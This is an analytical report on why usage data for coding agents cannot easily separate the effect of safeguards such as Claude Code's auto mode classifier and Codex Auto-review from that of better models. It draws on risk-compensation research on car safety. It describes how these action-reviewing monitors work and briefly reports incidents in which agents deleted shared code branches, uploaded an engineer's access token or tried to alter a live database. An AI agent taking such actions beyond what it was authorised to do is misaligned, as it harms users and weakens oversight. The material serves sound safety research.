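# Separating the effects of safeguards from the effects of better models in AI agent usage data

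## Why a new safeguard and a better model are hard to tell apart

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Companies that sell agents keep records of how people use them, called usage data or telemetry. Researchers study these records to learn how much work people delegate. Delegating here means letting the agent carry out a task without approving each step. Researchers also want to use the records to learn whether safeguards work. A safeguard is a product feature meant to stop or limit harmful actions by the agent. But companies often release a new safeguard at about the same time as a more capable model. Both give people a reason to delegate more, and the increase looks much the same in the records whichever one caused it.

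Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a release of this kind on 16 April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) covered the main item, a new model. Anthropic presented Opus 4.7 as a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6, with particular gains on the hardest programming tasks. The same announcement included several changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Subscribers on the Max plan got auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. The default effort level, which governs how much the model reasons before it acts, rose on all plans to a new setting called xhigh. A new command, /ultrareview, started a separate session that reads code changes and flags bugs.

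Suppose, using invented figures, that Max users left the agent to work alone in 30% of their sessions the week before the release and 40% the week after. They may have found the new model more reliable. According to Anthropic, early users were handing over "their hardest coding work", the kind that had needed close supervision. Or auto mode may have made them feel safer, or they may have stopped watching each step because /ultrareview would look for bugs at the end. The length of the agent's runs could rise even if users changed nothing, because Opus 4.7 reasons for longer at higher effort levels and the default level had just gone up.

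The week before may also have been a poor baseline. Axios reported complaints that Claude had been getting worse, including a widely shared post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer handle complex engineering reliably. If some of these users had started checking every step again, part of the rise would just be their return to the habits they had before Claude seemed to get worse.

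### Who approves what a coding agent does

A user asks a coding agent to do something, such as fix a failing test. The model reads some files and proposes an action, such as an edit or a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. This repeats until the model stops or the user interrupts it. Most of the actions are harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log of some that were not: an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database.

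The permission mode is the setting that decides which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code has several, and Anthropic's documentation describes three that matter here:

- In manual mode the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and uses of the network before they happen.
- Under auto mode the checking falls to a second model, and the user sees a request only in special cases.
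- In bypass mode almost everything runs at once, with neither a person nor a model checking it. The command that switches it on is called --dangerously-skip-permissions.

Moving away from manual mode doesn't necessarily reduce oversight, so these modes can't simply be ranked from safest to least safe. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the requests they see in manual mode, and its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives the figure as 97%. Much of this must be because most requests are routine. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Those users lose little oversight by switching to auto mode.

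The effect on the trend also depends on which mode a user switches from. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for someone who was running in bypass mode and "arguably a regression" for someone who was carefully approving every action. If an analyst counts both auto and bypass as unsupervised work, the first person's switch does not change the trend, even though a model now checks actions that nobody checked before. The second person's switch counts as an increase in unsupervised work.

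### How the automatic reviewers work

Anthropic first released auto mode on 24 March 2026, as a research preview for customers on the Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode sorts actions by how much damage they could do. File reads and searches run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect those afterwards with version control, which records the history of changes to code. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

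The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second reviews the same material with longer reasoning, which clears most of the false alarms. The classifier judges whether the user authorised the action, and a loosely related request is not enough. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

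OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands freely, and it needs approval only to act outside that area. Before April 2026, users could either approve these requests themselves or switch to Full Access, which removes the boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent judges each request by considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox stays the same and only who answers the requests changes.

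Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Codex asked to leave it for the other 720. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

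So the interruptions fall from 720 to 3 on the same work. A count of human approvals would make oversight seem to almost disappear, but the size of that drop is a poor measure of how much people's trust has changed. A user's decision to switch on Auto-review may well reflect trust, but the rest of the drop results from the product's design. Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety.

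### Why the two arrive together

OpenAI (2026) announced Auto-review on 23 April 2026, promising that Codex could "work longer with fewer approvals and safer execution". On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced a new model for Codex and said users could hand it a messy task with many parts "instead of carefully managing every step". A single April entry in OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists the model, Auto-review and a feature that lets Codex operate a web browser. In a bundled release like this one, a new model and a new safeguard reach the same users together. Both announcements also give reason to expect longer runs with less human involvement.

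Developers have a commercial reason to pair a new safeguard with a better model. Two approval requests are a minor interruption when an agent works for five minutes, but an agent that could work for six hours loses most of its value if its user has to stay at the desk to approve actions every few minutes. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it observed that manual approval meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, likewise notes that when sessions last for hours or run side by side, a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck. Freedom from interruption is also worth little with a weak agent, which tends to get stuck or go wrong soon after its user leaves. A stronger model therefore makes the safeguard more valuable to customers, and the safeguard makes the stronger model easier to sell. Anthropic says auto mode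 makes a later model, Claude Opus 5, "more practical to leave running for hours".

Even if a company didn't plan to release a safeguard and a new model together, the two would seldom be far apart. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, notes that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. If a company kept up that pace, a safeguard released on a random day would be at most three weeks from the nearest model release, and about a week and a half from it on average. Auto mode's debut in March did not coincide with a new Claude model, but it came only 23 days before Opus 4.7.

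The technical ties are harder to get around because auto mode does not run on older models. At launch it worked with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and according to the current documentation, it does not support Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Haiku 4.5 or the Claude 3 models on any provider. On some cloud platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, Opus users need version 4.7 or later. Analysts therefore cannot observe how people behave with an old model and the new safeguard.

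The reviewer is also a model, so a new model can improve the safeguard without anyone announcing a new safety feature. Auto mode's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Auto-review used a version of GPT-5.4, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user had intended. Changing the agent's model can also affect safety. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent will read) better than Opus 4.6 did, although its overall safety profile was similar and on some measures slightly weaker. "Capability upgrade", meaning a change of model or settings that makes the agent better at its tasks, and "safeguard" are still useful labels, but not every release can be cleanly separated into the two.

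### What usage data contain

Some of this could be untangled if the records were detailed enough, and they are fairly detailed. Anthropic publishes a list of the data that organisations can export about their own staff's use of Claude Code. (Anthropic's internal telemetry is separate.) Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its agents and models, adds measures that the company calculates from its own records. The main items are these:

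| Item | What the records contain | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model and effort level | The model's name and the effort setting for each request | Whether the user chose them or kept the default |
| Permission mode | Each switch, with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut | Why the user switched |
| Approvals | Whether each action got permission, and whether that came from a person or from a setting | Whether the person read the request |
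| Interruptions | Each time the user stopped the agent during a run | Whether the user saw a mistake, lost patience or already had what they needed |
| Length of run | The time from when the agent starts work to when it stops | Whether the task was harder, the model slower or the user more trusting |

The approvals column does not show why the program allowed an action without asking. The exported record gives the source as "config" whether the reason was the active permission mode, a rule the user once wrote, company policy, an earlier approval in the same session, or the tool being inherently safe. An analyst can follow the switches of permission mode and make a reasonable guess, but cannot tell from one entry whether the user was relying on the safeguard at that moment.

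The exported data mostly omit whether the agent did what the user wanted and how much was at stake, both of which matter a great deal for safety. The "success" field only records whether a tool ran without an error, so a command that deletes the wrong folder can count as a success. Claude Code leaves the text of the user's request out of the export unless the organisation turns it on, so a task in which a wrong action would do serious harm or be hard to undo can look just like a trivial one. To assess the stakes in its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude score the risk of individual actions from 1 to 10, using data from customers who build their own agents on its models.

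More data of the same kind would not help much. Another Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is enough data to measure a trend precisely, but auto mode launched during that period, and a precise measurement of the trend does not show what caused it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge a similar difficulty with run length in the autonomy study. A better model may finish the same job sooner, while a more ambitious user may give it a bigger job, and the researchers could measure only the net result.

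### Two explanations, and why the difference matters

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. A programmer who used to approve every command that touched a company's servers may leave those commands to an automatic reviewer once one is available. Handing over somewhat more work is sensible if the reviewer prevents most accidents.

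Better model performance could also explain the rise in delegation. A programmer who has watched the new model get ten tasks right in a row may see no reason to keep checking its work. In that case, the safeguard has little effect, and delegation would have risen without it. Under either explanation, the usage data contain a switch out of manual mode, fewer human approvals and longer runs.

The earlier availability of bypass mode seems to favour the first explanation. Bypass mode removed the prompts just as auto mode does, but without protection. Someone who stayed in manual mode until auto mode arrived had passed up that convenience, which suggests that the protection changed their mind. This is suggestive at best, because their employer may have forbidden bypass mode, or they may never have heard of it. On 16 April, the better model also arrived on the same day as auto mode, so some Max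 users might have been ready to work without the prompts anyway and chosen the safer of the two modes.

Anyone deciding whether the safeguard works needs to know which explanation is right. In an invented example, people hand an agent 1,000 consequential tasks a week without review, and it does something harmful in 10 of them. The example assumes for simplicity that, without the safeguard, the new model would do harm at the same rate per task as the old one. A new safeguard stops 80% of harmful actions, so the residual risk, meaning the chance of harm that remains with the safeguard in place, is 2 in 1,000 tasks. After the release, people hand over 5,000 such tasks a week, and 10 of them end in harm.

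If the safeguard caused all of the growth, then without it there would still be 1,000 tasks and 10 harmful outcomes. The safeguard has then prevented no harm on balance, although people completed 4,000 more tasks, which has some value. If the better model caused all of the growth, then without the safeguard there would be 5,000 tasks and 50 harmful outcomes, so the safeguard has prevented 40 of them. The observed usage and number of harmful outcomes are the same in both cases.

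The comparison also depends on what people would do without the safeguard, and they might not review each action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users moved to Full Access. Others wrote very broad exceptions, and in OpenAI's internal traffic a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". A security manager who forbids automatic review because delegation has gone up might push staff towards these habits, particularly if the better model made them want to delegate.

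The opposite mistake is to take rising delegation as proof that the safeguard is good. If people delegate more because a reviewer reassures them, they may do so whether or not the reviewer is any good, at least until something goes wrong. Some of the added delegation could then reflect more trust than the reliability of the agent and the safeguard justifies. A manager who made this mistake might let auto mode handle changes to a live payment system, though Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on such high-stakes infrastructure.

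## How two causes can produce the same change in behaviour

A person who trusts the new model more and a person who trusts the automatic reviewer face the same decision each time they hand over a task: whether to check what the agent does. The calculation below helps to explain why the two are hard to tell apart in usage data. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it leaves out a good deal, including the value of the work itself.

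### When checking stops being worthwhile

The calculation has five quantities:

- q is the probability that the agent attempts a harmful action during the task.
- c is the share of those actions that the safeguard stops.
- L is the loss if a harmful action gets through, so a more consequential task has a larger L.
- k is the cost of having a person review the agent's work, mostly in time.
- h is the share of the remaining harmful actions that this person catches.

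If nobody reviews the task, the expected loss (the probability of a loss times its size) is q(1−c)L. A review removes a share h of this, so on average it saves q(1−c)hL, and it costs k. Someone who wants the lowest total cost will skip the review when

q(1−c)hL ≤ k

The largest stake they leave unreviewed, L∗, is therefore

L∗ = k / (q(1−c)h)

Suppose a review costs $2 of someone's time and catches half of the harmful actions. The agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of tasks, and there is no safeguard yet. Then L∗ is $2 / (0.01 × 0.5), or $400. The user reviews any task that could cost more than $400 and lets the rest run. The table compares this case with three others: a model that is half as likely to do harm, a safeguard that stops half of all harmful actions, and both together.

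| Model | Safeguard | q | c | Largest unreviewed stake (L∗) | Expected loss at that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 1% | 0 | $400 | $4 |
| New | No | 0.5% | 0 | $800 | $4 |
| Old | Yes | 1% | 0.5 | $800 | $4 |
| New | Yes | 0.5% | 0.5 | $1,600 | $4 |

The better model and the safeguard each double the limit from $400 to $800, because each cuts the chance of a harmful action getting through from 1% to 0.5%, and the user's decision depends only on that chance. Even an analyst who knew the stakes of every task and which tasks people had reviewed could not tell which of the two had raised the limit. Real usage data contain far less information than that.

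Few users do calculations like these, but the problem still arises as long as people check less when they expect fewer accidents and don't much care whether the model or the safeguards prevent them.

The limit can also rise when nothing has become safer. If approval fatigue lowers the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches from 0.5 to 0.25, a review is worth half as much and L∗ again rises from $400 to $800. The expected loss at the limit is then $8. Something similar could happen if a better model writes code that its users find harder to follow.

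The last column of the table shows that the expected loss at the limit is always k/h, because q and c cancel out. For a task with $800 at stake, the expected loss under the old arrangement, after the user's review, was 1% × 0.5 × $800, or $4. With the safeguard, the user no longer reviews the task, and the expected loss is still $4. The user saves a $2 review, but the task is no safer. Risk compensation can therefore cancel a safeguard's safety benefit at the margin even when the user's beliefs are entirely correct and no one makes a mistake.

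The safeguard can still reduce expected loss on tasks where it doesn't change whether people review the work. Nobody reviewed a $300 task even before the safeguard, so its expected loss falls from $3 to $1.50. People still review a $1,000 task, and its expected loss falls from $5 to $2.50. The effect on total harm depends on how many tasks fall in each range. It also depends on whether people start handing over work they used to do themselves, which this calculation ignores.

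A weak safeguard can increase the harm on some tasks. If it stops only 20% of harmful actions, the limit rises from $400 to $500, and the user no longer reviews a $450 task. The expected loss on that task rises from $2.25 to $3.60. The user is still better off on average, because the extra $1.35 of expected loss is less than the $2 cost of the review.

### When the safeguard replaces the reviewer

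So far the user has been able to review the work on top of the safeguard. Auto mode is closer to a replacement for that review, so the user chooses between two arrangements. With human review, the expected cost is q(1−h)L + k. With the safeguard alone, it is q(1−c)L. The safeguard is the cheaper choice when

q(h−c)L ≤ k

The better choice now depends heavily on how well the person reviews. With q still at 1%, k at $2 and c at 0.5, a careful reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions is better off using the safeguard for stakes up to $500 and checking actions themselves above that. A tired reviewer who catches 30% is better off always using the safeguard, because it costs less than their own review and catches more harmful actions. This fits Anthropic's warning about auto mode for careful reviewers.

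When the careful reviewer switches at the $500 limit, the expected loss on the task rises fivefold, from $0.50 to $2.50. The switch is still reasonable, because the extra $2 is exactly what the review would have cost.

The two causes remain hard to separate here. A better model that halves q moves the careful reviewer's limit from $500 to $1,000, and so does a better safeguard that raises c from 0.5 to 0.7. The tired reviewer already prefers the safeguard at any stake, so a better model doesn't change that choice. An analyst who knew how well each person reviewed might find this difference somewhat useful, but usage data don't show that.

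### When trust is misplaced

Users act on their beliefs about the agent and the safeguard, which may be wrong. In the first version of the calculation, with q at 1%, if users believe the safeguard stops 80% of harmful actions when it really stops 50%, they skip review for tasks with up to $2 / (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5), or $2,000, at stake. At that limit they think they are accepting an expected loss of $4, but the true figure is 1% × 0.5 × $2,000, or $10, and a $2 review would have removed $5 of it.

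With accurate beliefs, these users would have stopped skipping reviews at $800. Between $800 and $2,000 they skip reviews that would have been worth their cost, and at the top of that range each skipped review leaves them $3 worse off on average. This suggests defining trust as misplaced when skipping a review adds more harm than the review costs. The condition is q(1−c)hL > k in the first version of the calculation, and q(h−c)L > k where the safeguard replaces the reviewer. Both use the true values of q, c and h, whatever the user believes.

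By this definition, a person can place trust well on one task and badly on the next. The users in the example are just as wrong about the safeguard when they give the agent a $600 task, but skipping the review is still the right decision.

The $2,000 limit doesn't show who is mistaken, or about what. Users would choose the same limit if they were right about the safeguard but believed that the agent attempted harm in 0.4% of tasks when the true rate was 1%. They would also choose it if the true rate were 0.4%, in which case their trust would not be misplaced. Telling these cases apart requires evidence on how often the agent attempts harm and what share of that harm the safeguard catches. Researchers can measure that share directly in experiments.

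Users can also make the opposite error if a company improves a safeguard without their noticing, for instance by giving the automatic reviewer a better model. Suppose c rises from 0.5 to 0.75 but users still believe it is 0.5. They keep their limit at $800, where the true expected loss falls from $4 to $2. Because they haven't changed their behaviour, they get the full safety gain, but they also spend $2 a time reviewing tasks between $800 and $1,600 that no longer need it.

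In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on people trusting automation too much or too little in ships, aircraft and factories. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities (overtrust) can lead people to misuse it, while trust that falls short of them (distrust) can lead people not to use it.

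Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Usage data record only reliance, so they don't show whether someone turned on auto mode because they trust it or because they have a deadline in an hour. A programmer can also overtrust an agent and still review everything because their employer insists on it. That programmer isn't delegating too much, so this isn't misplaced trust in the sense used here.

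Lee and See use "functional specificity" to describe how far a person trusts each part of a system separately, rather than having one level of trust for the whole. The idea is particularly relevant to bundled releases, because the calculation assumes that users have separate beliefs about the model and the safeguard. Many users may have only an impression that Claude Code or Codex has been getting better lately. If a survey asked them whether the model or the safeguard changed their habits, their answers might be little more than guesses, even though there would still be a fact about what they would have done if only one of the two had arrived.

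### Four outcomes, two of them observed

Statisticians call what a person would do under a given condition a potential outcome, whether or not the condition ever comes about. Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, use potential outcomes to define the effects of several two-way changes and of their combinations. With a model that is old or new and a safeguard that is present or absent, each user has four potential outcomes. Here they are for the user in the first calculation, with the largest unreviewed stake as the outcome:

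| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $400 | $800 |
| New model | $800 | $1,600 |

A bundled release moves this user from the top left of the table to the bottom right. At best, an analyst sees $400 before the release and $1,600 after it. The $1,200 difference is the joint effect of the model and the safeguard. Calculating their separate effects would require the amounts in the other two cells, but those combinations of model and safeguard never occur.

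If the illustration's missing cells are filled in using the formula, the new model alone would add $400, and so would the safeguard alone. Together they add $1,200, which is $400 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra $400 is the interaction. It arises because the safeguard doubles whatever limit the model makes possible.

Because the new model and the safeguard interact, an analyst cannot say in general how much of the rise belongs to the safeguard. If the analyst counts the new model first, it accounts for the step from $400 to $800, and the safeguard gets the remaining $800, or two thirds of the rise. If the analyst counts the safeguard first, it gets $400, or one third. Averaging the two orders gives each $600, but this is an accounting rule and does not predict what would happen if the company withdrew the safeguard.

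Which order to use often depends on the decision being made. A manager who will keep the new model and is deciding whether to turn off the safeguard needs the bottom row of the table, which shows $1,600 with the safeguard and $800 without it. For this manager, the safeguard's effect is $800, and its effect with the old model is irrelevant.

Whether the two effects interact can depend on the unit of measurement. If the analyst counts doublings instead of dollars, the model contributes one doubling, the safeguard contributes another, and the release contributes two, so there is no interaction. A claim that the two effects "add up" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

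Real analysts have no formula to fill in the missing cells. Take the invented figures for Max subscribers, who let the agent work alone in 30% of sessions before the April release and 40% after it. Assume for the moment that nothing else changed. All of the following are consistent with those two numbers:

| With the new model alone | With the safeguard alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | The model caused the whole rise |
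| 30% | 40% | The safeguard caused the whole rise |
| 35% | 35% | Each caused half, with no interaction |
| 30% | 30% | Neither had any effect without the other |
| 45% | 30% | The model raised delegation, and adding the safeguard lowered it |

The last row could occur because a reviewer that often blocks the agent reminds people how much can go wrong. To rule out any of the rows, an analyst needs data on people who had one change without the other. Companies sometimes create such groups by accident when they release a feature to different subscription plans on different dates. If those dates vary enough, the analyst may also be able to estimate the interaction between the two changes.

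We can safely attribute the change in behaviour to the safeguards and the better model together only if nothing else was changing, and the complaints about Claude before the April release are a reason to doubt that.

### Seat belts, brakes and the missing comparison

Road safety researchers have argued about the same difficulty for half a century. The best-known study, the economist Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), examined whether the safety rules the US government imposed on car makers in the 1960s had saved lives. Those rules covered several features at once. According to *Regulation* (2023), a Fraser Institute chapter on Peltzman's work, they included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel.

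Peltzman's theory of drivers resembles the calculation above. In a review of the research, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, Vrolix (2006) explains that Peltzman treated safety as something people trade against "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and recklessness. A device that makes a crash less deadly makes intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it, though the theory does not predict how much more.

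In a rival theory, the psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, so in the long run a safety device achieves nothing unless it changes the target. The threshold calculation doesn't support this theory, even though the expected loss at the limit stays at $4. That figure applies only to the last task a user leaves unreviewed, and the total can still fall, as it does for the $300 and $1,000 tasks.

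To measure the response, Peltzman needed to know how many people would have died on US roads without the rules. He estimated how death rates before the rules had varied with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend, then used these estimates to project deaths for the years after. Actual deaths were no lower than projected. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died. In a version for a think tank later that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he wrote more mildly that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

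The calculation has so far left out harm to other people. If drivers' behaviour explains the pedestrian deaths, one reason may be that drivers in safer cars don't give much weight to the danger to people outside. Likewise, a programmer who lets an agent run freely on a shared server may consider the damage to their own project and forget about everyone else's. L should include those other losses. If users leave them out, they will skip too many reviews even when they know exactly how reliable the agent and the safeguard are.

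Much of the criticism of Peltzman concerned his projection, which depended on how well he had accounted for changes in cars, roads and drivers during these years. H. C. Joksch rebuilt the time-series equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. He also thought that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and omitted important factors. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976) contains both his critique and Peltzman's response. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death figures and had not considered other data, which showed that the standards did save lives.

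Later researchers changed Peltzman's equations and got different answers. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, found his result quite sensitive to reasonable changes, and their own analysis suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives in the 1970s. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the direct protection from the devices far outweighed it. Vrolix lists the variables they added to Peltzman's: the share of driving on rural roads and on limited-access highways, the share of truck traffic, and the average weight of cars. All of these were changing at the same time as the rules.

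Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. In the same interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and disagree with him about the size of the response. That seems a fair summary of how the argument ended. Anyone who projects a pre-release trend in agent use past a bundled release is in much the same position, but has far less than Peltzman's two decades of earlier data for fitting the trend.

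Researchers in Munich avoided the projection in a trial of anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so that the car can still be steered. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994) reports that taxi drivers got cars with or without these brakes at random. According to Vrolix, the cars were of the same make and otherwise identical. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Because both groups drove in the same city in the same years, changes in traffic or road design would have affected them equally.

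The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without them, though the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to take evasive action. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. These differences are hard to explain by anything other than the brakes.

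The brakes may have reduced harm even though the number of accidents did not change. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, notes that the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and that the ones the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. He reads the trial as evidence of a net reduction in harm. Vrolix, however, describes a one-year follow-up at the same taxi company that found no difference in severity either. Analysts of agent safeguards could face the same disagreement if they count incidents without weighting them by severity.

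The trial compared two of the four potential outcomes, driving in one kind of car with and without the safeguard. It therefore measured the effect of the brakes in that car but not the interaction, since the brakes might have changed people's driving more, or less, in a better car. Taxi drivers may also respond differently from ordinary motorists.

Compensation may also vary between safeguards. One proposal in Vrolix's review is that people are more likely to compensate when they notice the measure, when it prevents accidents instead of making them less harmful, and when they gain something by changing their behaviour. Auto mode seems to meet all three conditions, because the approval requests disappear, the reviewer tries to block harmful actions before they happen, and the user saves time. This reasoning relies on an analogy with cars, so it can't replace measuring what users of agents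 do.

Evans also dealt with a case much like a bundled release. Seven General Motors models had no anti-lock brakes in their 1991 versions and had them as standard in 1992, so the new brakes always came in a newer car. In Texas, the 1992 versions had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, compared with 1,219 and 4,865 for the 1991 versions. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was about 26% lower in the cars with the new brakes. But newer cars crash differently anyway, and many of the 1992 cars were not yet on the road in the first months of the data. Evans found that the same ratio was about 10% lower for the 1992 cars among all other cars of the two model years. After correcting for this, he associated the brakes with an 18% reduction in the ratio.

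The correction assumes that the other cars show what a new model year does by itself. If some of them had also gained anti-lock brakes in 1992, the correction would have removed part of the effect Evans wanted to measure. For an agent, the equivalent comparison group would be users who received the new model on the same day but without the new safeguard.

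## What published trends in agent use show

Published figures on agent use rarely include a comparison group of that kind. Most track all of a product's users month by month or compare new users with experienced ones. Some still help narrow down the causes, mainly because of when the changes happened.

### Longer turns in Claude Code

For its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls each of these stretches a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

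Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable too, so the rise is limited to a very small share of use. Those few turns still matter, because an agent that runs for 45 minutes can do more damage than one that stops after 45 seconds. But a long turn doesn't always mean that the user trusts the agent or gave it an ambitious task. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's software, examined a small sample of very long runs. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. Another just checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output.

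Auto mode cannot have caused the rise, because Anthropic had not yet released it. An analyst who compares the months before and after the release is therefore starting from behaviour that was already changing.

### Does a smooth rise rule out better models?

Anthropic bases its main inference on the trend's smooth rise across model releases. It would expect sharp jumps at each launch "if autonomy were purely a function of model capability", so it concludes that several factors were probably at work. Heavy users may have come to trust the agent, people may have given it more ambitious tasks, and the product was improving.

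The word "purely" makes this a modest claim, and it is probably true. But better models could have caused most or even all of the rise and still produced a smooth line.

One reason a new model can produce a steady climb is that users don't all switch to it on the same day. Suppose, with invented figures, that one turn in 5,000 runs past 45 minutes on the old model and five in 5,000 do on the new one. If users switch steadily over twelve weeks, the chart will climb steadily too, reaching three turns in 5,000 at the halfway point, even though only the model matters. Anthropic doesn't show each model's share of turns beside the trend, so it is hard to know how gradually users switched. The switch was probably incomplete, because Anthropic (2026), in its June Economic Index report, found that its Opus models served only 54% of Claude Code sessions. The report also found that people gave Claude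 more autonomy in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat products, even when the same model served both.

People may also need time to learn what a new model can do. In Jellyfish's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes on Opus 4.6. On Opus 4.7 it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early use and settled near 90 by late April. (Jellyfish includes idle time in a turn, so these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 45 minutes.) Jellyfish suggests that the increase is delayed because a new model finishes the same work faster, and users gradually learn that they can give it longer jobs. If so, a better model could first shorten turns and then lengthen them, and no jump would appear on the release date.

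The Jellyfish chart shows Opus 4.7 in use from mid-March, a month before its public release, and Jellyfish doesn't explain this. If the early points come from a few customers with advance access, a small number of turns could have produced the spike. Opus 4.7 then settled within the range of Opus 4.6, so its lasting effect on the longest turns may have been small. Customers on the Team plan already had auto mode when Opus 4.7 came out, so splitting the data by model doesn't isolate the model's effect.

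Anthropic's use of a seven-day average matters less. It would spread a sudden jump from 25 to 45 minutes over a week, at about three minutes a day, which would still look steep on a chart covering several months. The averaging could hide a small jump, but it could not make one large jump look like a three-month rise.

If many new users arrive around the time of a model release, they could hide part of a jump in turn length. Suppose they contribute as many turns as existing users but none of the very long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns is then the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the published 99.9th percentile falls to what used to be the 99.8th, even if no existing user has changed their habits.

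Another problem with treating trust and capability as rival explanations is that a better model can itself increase trust. A user who trusts Claude Code more in January than in October may have spent those months watching a better model succeed. The model would then have caused the change, but with a delay, because the user's belief about how often the agent attempts harm, as used in the earlier calculation, took time to catch up with the true rate.

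A smooth trend is no better as evidence for the effect of a safeguard. A new safeguard would also produce a jump at its release date, but only if people responded to it immediately. A smooth trend is therefore evidence against an immediate response to any single release, whatever it contained.

Anthropic also argues that better models aren't the whole story because existing models could already do more than people let them do. The research organisation METR had estimated that Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic calls the gap between this and actual use a "deployment overhang", but warns that METR measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent runs. An overhang would allow delegation to grow for some time without a new model. But users may have good reason not to hand over a task that the agent fails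 half the time, so some of the gap could be caution that only a more reliable model would remove.

### What happened after January

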